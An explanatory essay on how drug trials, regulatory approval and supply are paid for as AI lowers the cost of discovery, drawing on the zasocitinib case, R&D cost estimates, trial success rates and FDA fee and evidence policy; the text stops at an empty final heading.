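# Paying for drug trials, approval and supply when AI makes discovery nearly free

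## How a drug gets from molecule to patient, and who pays

Drug development is the work of turning a chemical or biological substance into a medicine that doctors can prescribe. It begins with discovery, in which researchers find and design a candidate, a molecule to test as a possible drug. Next come animal safety tests, trials in people, review by a government regulator, manufacturing, and monitoring for harms while the drug is on sale. A company usually organises and pays for most of this, expecting to earn the money back from sales.

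Artificial intelligence is changing the start of this process far more than the rest. Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a drug developer, argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* that AI may make promising molecules much easier to find but does little to shorten the work of proving that they help patients. If they are right, more candidates will reach clinical trials that are about as slow and expensive as ever. Who should pay for trials, approval and supply, and by what rule, depends partly on what each step is for.

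### One drug from start to finish

Zasocitinib is a once-daily pill for psoriasis, a disease in which an overactive immune system causes itchy, scaly patches of skin. It is a small-molecule drug, so chemists can synthesise it, whereas biologic drugs come from living cells. The pill blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays inflammatory signals. Nimbus Therapeutics, a small American company, designed it with Schrödinger, which makes software for simulating molecules. In 2022 the Japanese drug maker Takeda agreed to buy the programme for up to $6 billion.

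Nimbus began discovery by scoring hundreds of possible targets and settled on TYK2 in the autumn of 2011, according to LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus’ Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022), an account by the company's co-founder and chairman. TYK2 closely resembles three related enzymes, and drugs that block those have caused heart and clotting problems, so Nimbus needed a molecule that would block only TYK2. For years the team targeted the site where the enzyme carries out its chemical reaction, which is almost identical across the family, and got only modest selectivity. It switched to a regulatory site on the same enzyme after scientists at Bristol Myers Squibb showed that drugs binding there could be much more selective.

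Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* describes how computers helped after the team switched to a new site on TYK2. Software screened 2.4 million commercially available compounds against models of that site and found three families of promising structures. Simulations then predicted how tightly each variant would bind to TYK2 and its relatives, so that chemists could concentrate on the best. The team had its candidate within two years of the switch. The label used in several places, including *Advancing therapeutic frontiers*, a review of drugs for bowel disease, is a loose guide here, because most of the design work relied on calculations from physics.

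The review calls zasocitinib AI-designed, which is true only if AI includes that kind of simulation. Rentosertib, a lung-disease drug that generative AI helped to create, meets a stricter definition. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced in September that the first patient in a late-stage trial had received it. Zasocitinib is further along, so it shows more of the route from molecule to patient.

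Before anyone takes a new drug, researchers must find out whether it can cause serious harm. They give it to animals, usually of two species and at high doses, and then examine the organs. The sponsor, the company or body that runs the trials and applies for approval, does this in its own laboratories or hires others to do it. In the United States, the work must follow the Food and Drug Administration's rules on staff, equipment and written procedures, according to the FDA's *Step 2*. The animal tests need larger amounts of the compound, so manufacturing also begins at this stage. Strict rules govern that production too, according to EUPATI's guide for patients, *Step 6. Non-Clinical Safety Testing*.

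The sponsor then asks the regulator for permission to test the drug in people. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, the application must contain the animal results, manufacturing information and a plan for the trials, and the agency has 30 days to review it. The FDA can halt a trial that would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. Nimbus applied in November 2019.

Trials in people normally come in phases, which doctors carry out to the sponsor's plan and usually at its expense. In phase 1, 20 to 100 people take the drug so that researchers can learn what dose the body tolerates. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients to look for first signs of benefit, and much of its purpose is to choose a dose. Nimbus's main phase 2 trial gave 259 patients one of four daily doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. *New and Emerging Oral/Topical Small-Molecule Treatments for Psoriasis* reports that disease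 scores improved by at least 75% in 44% of patients on 5 mg, 68% on 15 mg and 67% on 30 mg, against 6% on placebo. The 2 mg dose did not clearly beat placebo. Doubling the dose from 15 mg to 30 mg gained nothing on that measure, but *From Convenience to Clinical Efficacy* reports that the highest dose did best on stricter measures.

Phase 3 measures benefit and harm in large groups, typically 300 to 3,000 people over one to four years. It usually includes the pivotal trials, whose results are the main evidence for approval. Takeda took over zasocitinib at this point and tested it against two pills already on the market (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). One of them, Sotyktu, blocks the same enzyme. After 16 weeks, zasocitinib had completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients, compared with 13.9% on Sotyktu (Campbell, 2026, *EADV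 2026*).

The larger trials also gave better evidence on harm. Phase 2 had recorded two serious adverse events, too few to compare the groups. AJMC (2026) reports that 3% of patients on zasocitinib had a serious adverse event in phase 3, compared with under 1% on placebo and 1.5% on apremilast, the other rival pill. Takeda saw no new safety concern in this. Patients may have spent longer on zasocitinib than on placebo, so the raw gap does not prove that the drug was responsible, but a regulator has to look into a difference like this.

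The FDA is now reviewing Takeda's psoriasis pill. Its specialists examine all the data and decide whether to approve the drug. They consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the patients who would take it, and whether the company can make every batch to the same standard. Takeda's application rests on data from nearly 3,000 patients in phase 3 trials, and the agency should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). If the FDA approves the pill, Takeda or its contractors must produce it at commercial scale.

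Nobody can have complete safety information about a drug when it is approved, notes Biotility, a training centre at the University of Florida. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a one-in-four chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 people. Companies and regulators therefore keep collecting safety reports after launch, and sponsors sometimes run further trials with several thousand patients.

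### The originator and the copier

The legal scholar Talha Syed, in INET's *Rethinking Pharmaceutical Innovation Policy*, separates two pieces of the knowledge this testing produces: knowledge of the compound, and the trial data showing that it is safe and works in people. Both have the features of what economists call a public good, since one firm's use of the knowledge leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to keep others from using it. Keeping trial results secret helps little, because every rival learns from the approval that the drug works.

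Since the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, American regulators have let companies that make generics, or copies of brand-name drugs, rely on the originator's trial data and skip most of the expense of producing their own. Generics cost 75% to 85% less than the brand-name product on average, according to figures INET published.

Suppose rivals could copy a new drug from its first day on sale. In this invented example, an originator spends $1 billion on trials of a pill that any company can make for $1. Buyers would take 100 million pills a year at a price of $1, and 10 million fewer for each dollar added to the price. A copier enters at $1.10, and the originator has to match that price or lose its customers. If the two split the market, each sells about 50 million pills a year at a margin of 10 cents, earning roughly $5 million. The copier, which paid for no trials, makes a profit, but the originator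 would need about 200 years to recover its $1 billion.

In practice, the originator is even worse off, because it has also paid for candidates that failed, while the copier copies only drugs that worked. Investors expect this, so they do not fund the trials. Neither firm then sells the pill, and patients who would have paid several dollars for it cannot get it.

### Ways of paying

One remedy is to delay copies. A patent gives an inventor the right, usually for 20 years from filing, to stop others making, using or selling the invention. Data exclusivity is a period in which rivals may not rely on the first company's trial data to get their copies approved. Market exclusivity goes further, because for a set period the regulator will not approve a competing copy, or will not let it onto the market. Syed favours exclusivity because patents mainly protect the compound and protect the trial data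 only indirectly.

The alternative is to pay the developer more directly. Push funding is money towards the work itself, whether or not it succeeds. Pull funding is money that a funder promises for a successful result and hands over only on delivery. The main forms are these:

- Public funding of trials is push funding in which a government pays for the tests and bears the loss if the drug fails.
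- A prize is a reward for a result, in place of profits from sales or on top of them.
- An advance market commitment is a binding promise, made before a product exists or is available at scale, to subsidise purchases at a set price.
- A subscription payment is a fixed yearly fee for access to a drug, however much of it doctors use.
- A transferable exclusivity voucher rewards a company for developing one drug with a right to extend the exclusivity of another, and the company can sell that right.

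Push and pull funding differ in who carries the risk. A company that hopes for a prize has to find the money for its trials first, and it loses that money if the drug fails. Patents and exclusivity periods also leave this risk with the company, but the reward comes from whoever buys the drug.

### Incentive against access

Exclusivity would let the originator in the example recover the cost of its trials. With no copier, its yearly profit in millions of dollars at price p is (p − 1) × (110 − 10p), which is highest at a price of $6. At that price it sells 50 million pills and earns $250 million a year, enough to cover the trials in four years, leaving aside interest and failures. But buyers go without another 50 million pills a year that would have cost $1 each to make and that they valued at between $1 and $6. They lose $125 million a year in benefits that no one else gains.

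If a government paid for the trials and let anyone make the pill, the price would fall to about $1 and the loss would disappear.

| Arrangement | Price | Pills sold a year | Originator's yearly profit | Who pays for the trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free copying | $1.10 | 99 million | about $5 million | nobody, so the pill never appears |
| Exclusivity | $6 | 50 million | $250 million | buyers |
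| Public funding | about $1 | 100 million | none needed | taxpayers |

Insurance only partly protects patients from the high price. An insurer or health service charged $6 a pill may reserve the drug for the sickest patients, or pass the cost on through premiums or taxes.

The last row of the table looks best only because the example assumes that the pill works and that the government chose it. Under exclusivity, no central body has to make that choice. Companies bet on what buyers will pay for and profit when they guess right, but this also gives them less reason to work on diseases whose sufferers have little money. Public money avoids the high price, but the government then needs an official, a panel or a formula to determine which drugs are worth buying and how much they are worth.

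Zasocitinib shows how hard it can be to judge whether a drug is worth funding. When Nimbus began its phase 2 trial in August 2021, Sotyktu, a pill against the same enzyme, was about a year from launch. A public funder could reasonably have refused to pay for a second such pill, and patients would have lost a drug that clears the skin more than twice as often. Private investors took the risk, and pharmaphorum reports that some analysts now expect sales to peak at $5 billion a year if the drug is approved for further diseases. The investors' reward comes from those sales, which health systems will pay for.

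### Is discovery nearly free?

The history of Nimbus is a reason to examine the assumption, common in arguments for new payment rules, that AI will make discovery nearly free. Its chief executive, Jeb Keiper, has recalled that the founders planned to spend $10 million and have five drug candidates in two years. They got one in five years, for $50 million, which included investment in the company's technology and other projects.

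Tools have improved a lot since then. Schrödinger says its methods require fewer than 1,000 synthesised molecules over one and a half to three years, compared with about 5,000 over four to six years for traditional design. Schrödinger sells these methods, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the two years from the change of site to the zasocitinib candidate are consistent with the timeline it claims.

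Those two years were only part of the search. Eight years passed between the choice of TYK2 and the application to begin human trials, and the FDA's decision is expected seven and a half years after that application. Researchers spent much of the search learning which site on the enzyme to target, and laboratory work at another company helped settle the question. Designing a molecule for a known site may well become nearly free, but researchers will still need to know which target matters in a human disease. For a target that no drug has yet reached, they may find out only in the trials themselves. The overall savings from cheaper design also depend on how much of the total cost came from discovery.

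## What is left to pay for when discovery costs almost nothing

Work done before human trials accounts for about 31% of what companies spend on each approved drug, or about 43% if the total includes the return that investors could have earned while they waited. Most of the cost would therefore remain even if AI made all of that work free. Both shares come from *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016), which is also the source of the often-quoted figure of $2.6 billion per drug. Other researchers have reached lower totals, and the reasons matter when setting the size of a reward.

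### Estimates of the cost of a drug

If a company tests ten candidates and regulators approve one, researchers usually include the cost of the other nine in the cost of the approved drug. Most studies also report a capitalised cost, which is the money spent plus the return that money could have earned elsewhere before the drug went on sale.

DiMasi and colleagues asked ten drug companies for confidential spending records on 106 randomly selected drugs. They averaged the cost of each phase, adjusted for the chance of failure, and estimated spending of $1,395 million per approved drug in 2013 prices. Adding a return of 10.5% a year brought the capitalised cost to $2,558 million, so the return makes up 45% of that total.

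Olivier Wouters, Martin McKee and Jeroen Luyten (2020), in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market*, used companies' public financial filings instead. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Andrew Mulcahy and colleagues (2025) worked from the trials themselves in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, pricing each one by its size and length. Michael Schlander and colleagues (2021) reviewed 22 earlier studies in *How Much Does It Cost to Research and Develop a New Drug?*

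| Study | Evidence | Capitalised cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | Confidential records on 106 drugs | Mean $2.6 billion |
| Wouters and colleagues | Public filings on 63 drugs approved 2009–2018 | Median about $1 billion, mean about $1.3 billion |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | Trial size and length for 38 drugs approved in 2019 | Median $0.7 billion, mean $1.3 billion |
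| Schlander and colleagues | Review of 22 studies | $0.16 billion to $4.5 billion |

Researchers disagree partly because they had data on different companies. Large firms seldom publish their spending drug by drug, so the figures in public filings come mostly from small firms, which may run leaner programmes. The confidential records cover bigger firms, but outsiders cannot check them, and the Tufts University centre where DiMasi works takes money from drug companies.

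The choice between mean and median matters as much. A few drugs that are very expensive to develop pull the mean far above the median. In the RAND study, removing two of the 38 drugs lowered the mean from $1.3 billion to $950 million. The median better describes a typical drug, but a payment system that supports the whole industry must cover the mean, because it has to pay for the expensive drugs too.

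*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years. Computational design and automated screening improved over the same period, which is a reason to doubt that better discovery tools alone will lower the total cost.

### The bill with discovery set to zero

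DiMasi and colleagues split their total at the point where human testing begins, which allows a simple calculation.

| Millions of 2013 dollars per approved drug | Before human trials | Human trials | Total | Saving if earlier work were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | 430 | 965 | 1,395 | 31% |
| Capitalised cost | 1,098 | 1,460 | 2,558 | 43% |

The capitalised saving is larger because companies pay for early research years before they pay for trials. At 10.5% a year, the early $430 million grows to $1,098 million in about 9.4 years, while the $965 million for trials has only a little over four years to grow. The gap between the two shares would be smaller for an investor who expects a lower return.

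Both shares are upper limits on what AI could save through design, because the money spent before human trials also pays for animal safety tests and for making the material they use. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) breaks the early stages down more finely, using data from Eli Lilly and other companies. In its model, preclinical testing accounts for about 22% of the early spending and 18% of its capitalised cost. Applying those proportions to DiMasi's figures lowers the possible savings to about 24% and 35%. Combining two datasets is rough, but it gives a better idea of what free design would be worth.

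On these numbers, designing the molecule accounts for a third of the capitalised cost. That is a lot of money, so ProMarket goes too far in arguing that design was never the expensive part. But most of the cost lies elsewhere, and someone still has to pay the other $965 million in cash for each approved drug.

The calculation also assumes that cheap design leaves the trials unchanged. DiMasi's figures imply that companies spend about $114 million on trials for each candidate that enters them, and that about 11.8% of those candidates win approval. If companies responded to cheap design by testing weaker candidates, and the success rate fell to 8.2%, trial spending per approved drug would rise to about $1,395 million, which would cancel the whole saving. Better candidates would reduce trial spending per approved drug, so the success rate matters more than the price of design alone.

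### Why phase 2 matters most

Most drug candidates that enter human trials never reach patients. The table gives the average cost and success rates from DiMasi's study, alongside success rates for 2011 to 2020 from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade association.

| Step | Average cost per candidate tested | Success rate, DiMasi | Success rate, 2011–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
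| Phase 1 | $25 million | 60% | 52% |
| Phase 2 | $59 million | 36% | 29% |
| Phase 3 | $255 million | 62% | 58% |
| Regulator's review | not separate | 90% | 91% |
| Phase 1 to approval | | 11.8% | 7.9% |

Phase 2 has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first serious test of whether a drug helps patients. Lack of benefit caused 51% of phase 2 failures and 66% of phase 3 failures, according to Arrowsmith's figures in deepphenotype's *Sources & Evidence*.

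In *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Andreas Bender and colleagues (2026) modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success at different points in drug development to see which would help most. Shaywitz (2026), a co-author, reports in *AI in Drug R&D* that raising clinical success, especially around phase 2, had the greatest effect.

The following calculation uses DiMasi's averages to illustrate the same point. It assumes that when fewer candidates fail, companies need to design and test fewer for each approval.

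| Change | Spending per approved drug | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,395 million | |
| A fifth off the cost of work before trials | $1,309 million | 6% |
| A fifth fewer phase 1 failures | $1,318 million | 6% |
| A fifth fewer phase 3 failures | $1,242 million | 11% |
| A fifth fewer phase 2 failures | $1,145 million | 18% |
| Free work before trials | $965 million | 31% |
| Half as many phase 2 failures | $948 million | 32% |

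Halving phase 2 failures would save about as much as making everything before human trials free. Doing both would cut spending to roughly $720 million, about half of today's total.

Shaywitz reports that much AI research concentrates on finding molecules that bind to a biological target, because researchers have plenty of labelled data for this and can test predictions quickly. Public databases list more than a million molecules known to act on such targets, but companies have brought only thousands of drugs to market. A molecule that binds well must still reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, avoid serious harm and change the course of a disease.

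Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, sees the choice of target as the main problem. By Shaywitz's account, she argues that AI has become good at designing a drug once scientists know which mechanism to hit, but that they often choose the wrong one. She also finds companies crowding around the same biology. In 2024, just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it, accounted for about a quarter of the drug-target pairings in development. Cheap design could easily make that crowding worse, because familiar targets are the easiest to design for.

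### How AI-designed drugs have done in people

AI-designed drugs seem to do well in phase 1 and about as well as other drugs in phase 2. The main evidence is an analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) at the Boston Consulting Group. Philipp Dubach says it found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1, compared with 40% to 65% historically. About 40% succeeded in phase 2.

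A phase 1 success mainly means people tolerated the drug, and good chemistry can plausibly help with that. If 85% of candidates passed phase 1 and nothing else changed, spending per approved drug would fall by about 14%, by DiMasi's figures. The saving would be smaller if the extra candidates that passed then failed in phase 2.

The phase 2 result is very weak evidence because only about ten molecules had finished that phase. Four successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, so AI could be making drugs much more likely to work, or less likely, and a sample that small might not show it.

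Individual drugs give a more detailed picture, although the people who list them disagree about which ones count.

| Drug | What the software did | Disease | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Simulated how molecules bind to a known target | Psoriasis | Beat two rival pills in phase 3; under FDA review |
| Rentosertib | Chose the target and generated the molecule | Lung fibrosis | Encouraging small trial; now in phase 3 |
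| DSP-1181 | Helped design the molecule | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Abandoned after phase 1 |
| BEN-2293 | Helped choose the target | Atopic dermatitis | Missed its goals for benefit |
| VRG50635 | Helped choose the target | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Failed in an early trial |
| REC-994 | Matched an existing compound to a new disease | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Safe, with little sign of benefit |
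| SGR-2921 | Simulated how molecules bind to a known target | Leukaemia | Halted after two deaths |

Rentosertib is the clearest test of AI's contribution because software took part in both main discovery decisions. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that Insilico took about 18 months to go from finding the target to naming a candidate. The target, TNIK, is an enzyme that helps drive lung scarring.

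The drug's phase 2 evidence is promising but limited. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the trial put 71 patients in China on one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to study safety. Each group had about 18 patients. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the volume of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. A difference that large would matter to patients if it lasted, but in groups this small, a few unusual patients could account for much of it.

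Insilico Medicine calls its new phase 3 trial the world's first for a generative AI-driven drug, but that depends on definitions. Generate:Biomedicines, which uses generative AI to design proteins, had taken its lead drug into phase 3 months earlier, according to a report on the drug-industry database Patsnap Synapse. Zasocitinib, if it counts as AI-designed, entered phase 3 even earlier.

Whether AI has had a late-stage success also depends on whether zasocitinib, which beat an established rival in phase 3, is labelled an AI drug. If it isn't, supporters have to rely on trials still under way or on a broader definition of AI. Moderna and Merck, for example, use AI to choose tumour targets for each patient in a personalised cancer treatment, and their phase 3 trial met its goals. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) treats that as decision-making for individual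 patients more than as drug development.

The failures are just as hard to interpret. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, lists DSP-1181 as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in 2020. It also lists the discontinuation of SGR-2921, which came from Schrödinger, the company whose methods helped to produce zasocitinib. The same approach to design therefore led to one of the field's best results and one of its worst. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes VRG50635 as a drug that AI identified. REC-994, whose disappointing trial Fortune (2025) covers, was instead an old compound tested for a new use, so its failure isn't evidence about whether AI can design good molecules.

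Andrew Hedin, an investor at Bessemer Venture Partners, warned against lumping all these drugs together when MedCity News (2023) asked about an earlier run of failures. He has a financial interest in the field, but the data in the table support his point. A fair comparison would group the drugs by what the software contributed and by how well scientists already understood the target, but there are too few late-stage results to do that yet.

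### AI companies start developing drugs

AI laboratories are now buying drug companies as well as selling them software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bought the biotech start-up Coefficient Bio in April 2026 for a reported $400 million in stock, according to *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* (Dogum, 2026). In October, Anthropic disclosed that it had bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy, whose programmes became Anthropic's first in-house drugs. OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio the same month, aiming to build AI agents that connect scientific findings with studies and development decisions.

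Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, raised $5 billion in November. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had not yet put a drug into human trials as of January. Part of the new money is meant to move its candidates into those trials.

These companies will soon face the costs their software does not remove. At DiMasi's average, $5 billion would cover the trial spending behind about five approved drugs at 2013 prices, and fewer at today's. Larger budgets could still improve the odds of success if the companies use them to collect better human data, which is scarcer than computing power.

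### Will better candidates make trials shorter?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to speed up trials as well. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that trials might take one year as AI gets better at designing drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded a project to make trials more efficient, disputes this in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She separates the chance that a trial succeeds from the time it takes to run. A better molecule raises the chance of success, but doctors still have to recruit patients and follow them until the outcome appears.

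A good statistical argument supports Amodei's view. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. Smaller trials can recruit faster and cost less. A very large benefit can also justify stopping a trial early.

Zasocitinib shows the limits of the argument that better molecules need smaller, shorter trials. It completely cleared patients' skin more than twice as often as its rival Sotyktu, and a trial with about 60 people in each group would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. But Takeda's application draws on data from nearly 3,000 patients, because regulators also want evidence about less common harms, longer use and different kinds of patient. The main results took at most 16 weeks to appear, but the FDA's decision will come more than seven years after the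 request to begin human trials. Much of that time went on things a better molecule would not change.

Teslo's example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones after menopause. Researchers have an unusually reliable animal model for it, and 83.7% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8%. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage trials. Even when a drug is likely to work, a company typically has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years to prove that it prevents fractures, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

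Cheap generic drugs for osteoporosis probably discourage investment too, so trial costs may not explain all of the decline. But the example shows that trials can be slow and expensive even when the success rate is high. For Amodei's forecast to hold across medicine, new drugs would need large effects that appear within months, and regulators would have to accept less safety evidence or earlier signs of benefit. Researchers would also need to prove that those early signs predict patients' later outcomes. Teslo reports that doing so for bone density took 12 years.

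A rival forecast is that cheap discovery will produce a queue for testing. Tomašev and colleagues argue that without large investment in testing, automated idea generation will just move the backlog to the laboratory. Clinical trials also need volunteers, and if AI produces treatments for narrower groups of patients, each trial will have fewer eligible people to recruit. In *Beyond Discovery*, Morris (2026) sees investors already turning to companies that help run trials, as AI adds to the number of drug candidates.

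Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* offers some historical support, reporting that the number of drugs in development doubled while yearly approvals stayed roughly level, with 50 new drugs in 2024. Formation Bio markets itself as making trials more efficient, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that limited trial capacity holds back approvals. The extra candidates may instead have been weaker, or near-copies aimed at the same few targets, in which case approvals would have stayed level even with unlimited trial capacity.

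A queue will form if promising drug candidates multiply faster than the money, patients and trial sites available to test them. Developers could avoid this if they learned to discard bad candidates early, designing a thousand molecules and sending only the best one into trials. That would require much better predictions of which drugs will help people, and the data to train those predictions comes largely from human trials. Shaywitz notes that a better test of whether drugs will work also helps the competitors of the company that paid to develop it. Private firms therefore have too little reason to pay for the tools that would make cheap discovery most useful.

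## The cost of approval and manufacturing

In the fiscal year that began in October 2026, a company pays a fee of $4,600,753 to ask the FDA to approve a drug based on clinical data, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. By DiMasi's figures, human trials cost about 200 times as much for each approved drug. A change in the evidence the FDA accepts can therefore save or cost a company far more than any change in the fee.

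### Who pays for review

Congress introduced these fees in 1992 to speed up decisions. Companies pay the application fee on submission and do not get it back if the FDA reviews the drug and rejects it. They also pay $416,857 a year for each product on sale, up to five products per approved application. Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee, and the FDA can waive it for a small company's first application.

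By law, the yearly charges supply 80% of the FDA's fee revenue and application fees supply 20%, according to the agency's notice in the Federal Register. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* gives a base of about $1.5 billion in fee revenue for 2027, before inflation and other adjustments. Taxpayers fund the rest of the FDA's work on drugs, which has been the smaller share in recent years. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, so the fees come to about $30 million per approval. That overstates the cost of a review, because the fees also pay for advice during trials, changes to existing drugs and safety monitoring.

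During a review, doctors go through the results and side effects, statisticians check the company's analyses, chemists examine the production method and inspectors visit factories. If they find a serious gap, the FDA sends the company a letter listing what it must fix, and the company can resubmit without paying again.

The FDA normally aims to decide on a novel drug within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six months if the drug has priority. Companies can earn or buy vouchers for priority review. In June 2025 the agency announced a separate scheme that aims for one to two months when a drug serves a national priority, such as making medicines in the United States. Cutting ten months to two would help patients, but the eight months saved are a small part of the time a drug like zasocitinib spends in trials.

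The law behind the fees expires in September 2027. The FDA and the drug industry have negotiated terms for the following five years, which the agency must send to Congress by January 15, 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The agreement covers deadlines, meetings and staffing, and does not commit the FDA to approving any product. Critics can still fairly object that companies help write the terms on which the FDA will review their products.

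Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) describes a proposal to halve the application fee for drugs with at least one phase 1 trial in the United States. At today's rate, that would save $2.3 million, but only about one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches an application. When a company is choosing where to run the trial, the expected saving is therefore roughly $230,000. A typical phase 1 trial costs $25 million, so the discount probably won't change where many companies run their trials.

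### If applications multiply

The FDA's fee income would grow much more slowly than its workload. If applications doubled next year, income from application fees would double too, but total fee revenue would rise by only about 20%. That increase would then shrink as the extra applications lowered the fee for each one. The FDA sets the fee using a ten-year average of fee-paying applications, according to Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026).

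The current agreement includes an adjustment that lets the FDA raise more money when it forecasts a heavier workload. Akin Gump reports that the new terms would limit the use of this adjustment and cut base revenue by $48.3 million, or about 3%, while reserving enough to return staffing to its 2025 level. Because the terms aim for 2025 staffing, they make little allowance for a surge in AI-designed drugs.

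The pressure on the FDA would start well before companies apply for approval. Companies pay no user fee when they ask to begin human trials, but the agency has to check every request. At the 2011–2020 success rate, about 13 candidates enter human trials for every one that reaches the market. If cheap design produces more candidates and a larger share of them fail, the FDA will do more of this unpaid work for each drug that eventually brings in fees.

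The FDA is already short of staff. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency is still recovering from the layoffs and early retirements of 2025. Its leadership also keeps changing. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reported Sara Brenner's appointment in December. She is the third person to run the FDA this year. AI tools may help reviewers read applications faster, but inspectors still have to visit the factories.

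### One trial or two

American law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The FDA traditionally asked for two well-controlled trials, but since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence. In February, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would become the norm. Makary was then the FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for biologics. Both have since left those posts, but the agency put the policy into draft guidance in June.

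Confirmatory evidence can come from laboratory work on how the drug acts, from a related disease or from other drugs of the same type. Prasad and Makary argue that a second trial made sense when companies tested substances without knowing much about their biology, but that it adds less now. They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. They point out that two badly designed trials can mislead regulators just as one can. They still reserve the right to ask for a second trial when, for example, a drug's mechanism is vague.

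How much a second trial adds depends on how many of the candidates work. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial, which is the usual standard, and a working drug has a 90% chance. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 candidates.

| Share of candidates that work | Trials required | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
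| 1 in 10 | One | 900 | 225 | 80% |
| 1 in 10 | Two | 810 | 6 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | One | 90 | 248 | 27% |
| 1 in 100 | Two | 81 | 6 | 93% |

When one candidate in a hundred works, most of the drugs that pass a single trial are ineffective. A second independent trial screens out nearly all of these, but it also rejects a tenth of the working drugs that passed the first.

Candidates that reach phase 3 today are much more likely to work than either row assumes. About 60% succeed there, which is the pass rate this arithmetic would give if two-thirds of them worked. A positive result from a single trial would then be correct about 98% of the time. The estimate is rough, because companies also abandon drugs for commercial reasons and many companies ran two phase 3 trials, but it suggests that one trial is often enough for the kind of candidate tested now.

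Cheap design could change that by sending many weaker candidates into trials. If only one candidate in a hundred worked, and phase 2 passed 80% of the working drugs and 10% of the useless ones, about 7% of the drugs entering phase 3 would work. About 74% of the drugs that then passed one pivotal trial would work. The one-trial policy is therefore safer when phase 2 is rigorous than when companies skip it or run it on a handful of patients.

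In its June draft guidance, the FDA warns that the 2.5% standard may be too lenient for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before the trial, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The agency would also accept weaker statistical results in some cases where other evidence is strong.

A stricter threshold can partly replace a second trial. If one candidate in a hundred works, lowering the chance that a useless drug passes from 2.5% to 0.23% would mean that 80% of the drugs that pass work. The trial would need about 60% more patients to keep its 90% chance of detecting a working drug. With two trials, 93% of the drugs that pass work. Matching that with a single trial would take about 90% more patients, which removes most of the saving over running a second trial.

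This arithmetic covers only whether the drug works. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) notes that approval also requires enough safety data, and fewer trials usually mean fewer patients. A harm that strikes one person in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing among 3,000 people who take the drug, but only a 78% chance among 1,500. An expert quoted in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* makes a similar point about diabetes and high cholesterol, where so many different people take a drug that even one large trial may miss some benefits and risks. Monitoring after approval can find some of those harms, but only after patients have experienced them.

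Approvals based on one trial were already common before the announcement. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one has been the most common number of studies supporting an approval since 2017, and worries that the evidence is getting weaker. A count of studies can't show whether more ineffective drugs are being approved, since one large trial may provide stronger evidence than two small ones. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reported that former senior FDA officials criticized how the agency developed and announced the policy.

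### When a useless drug is worth testing

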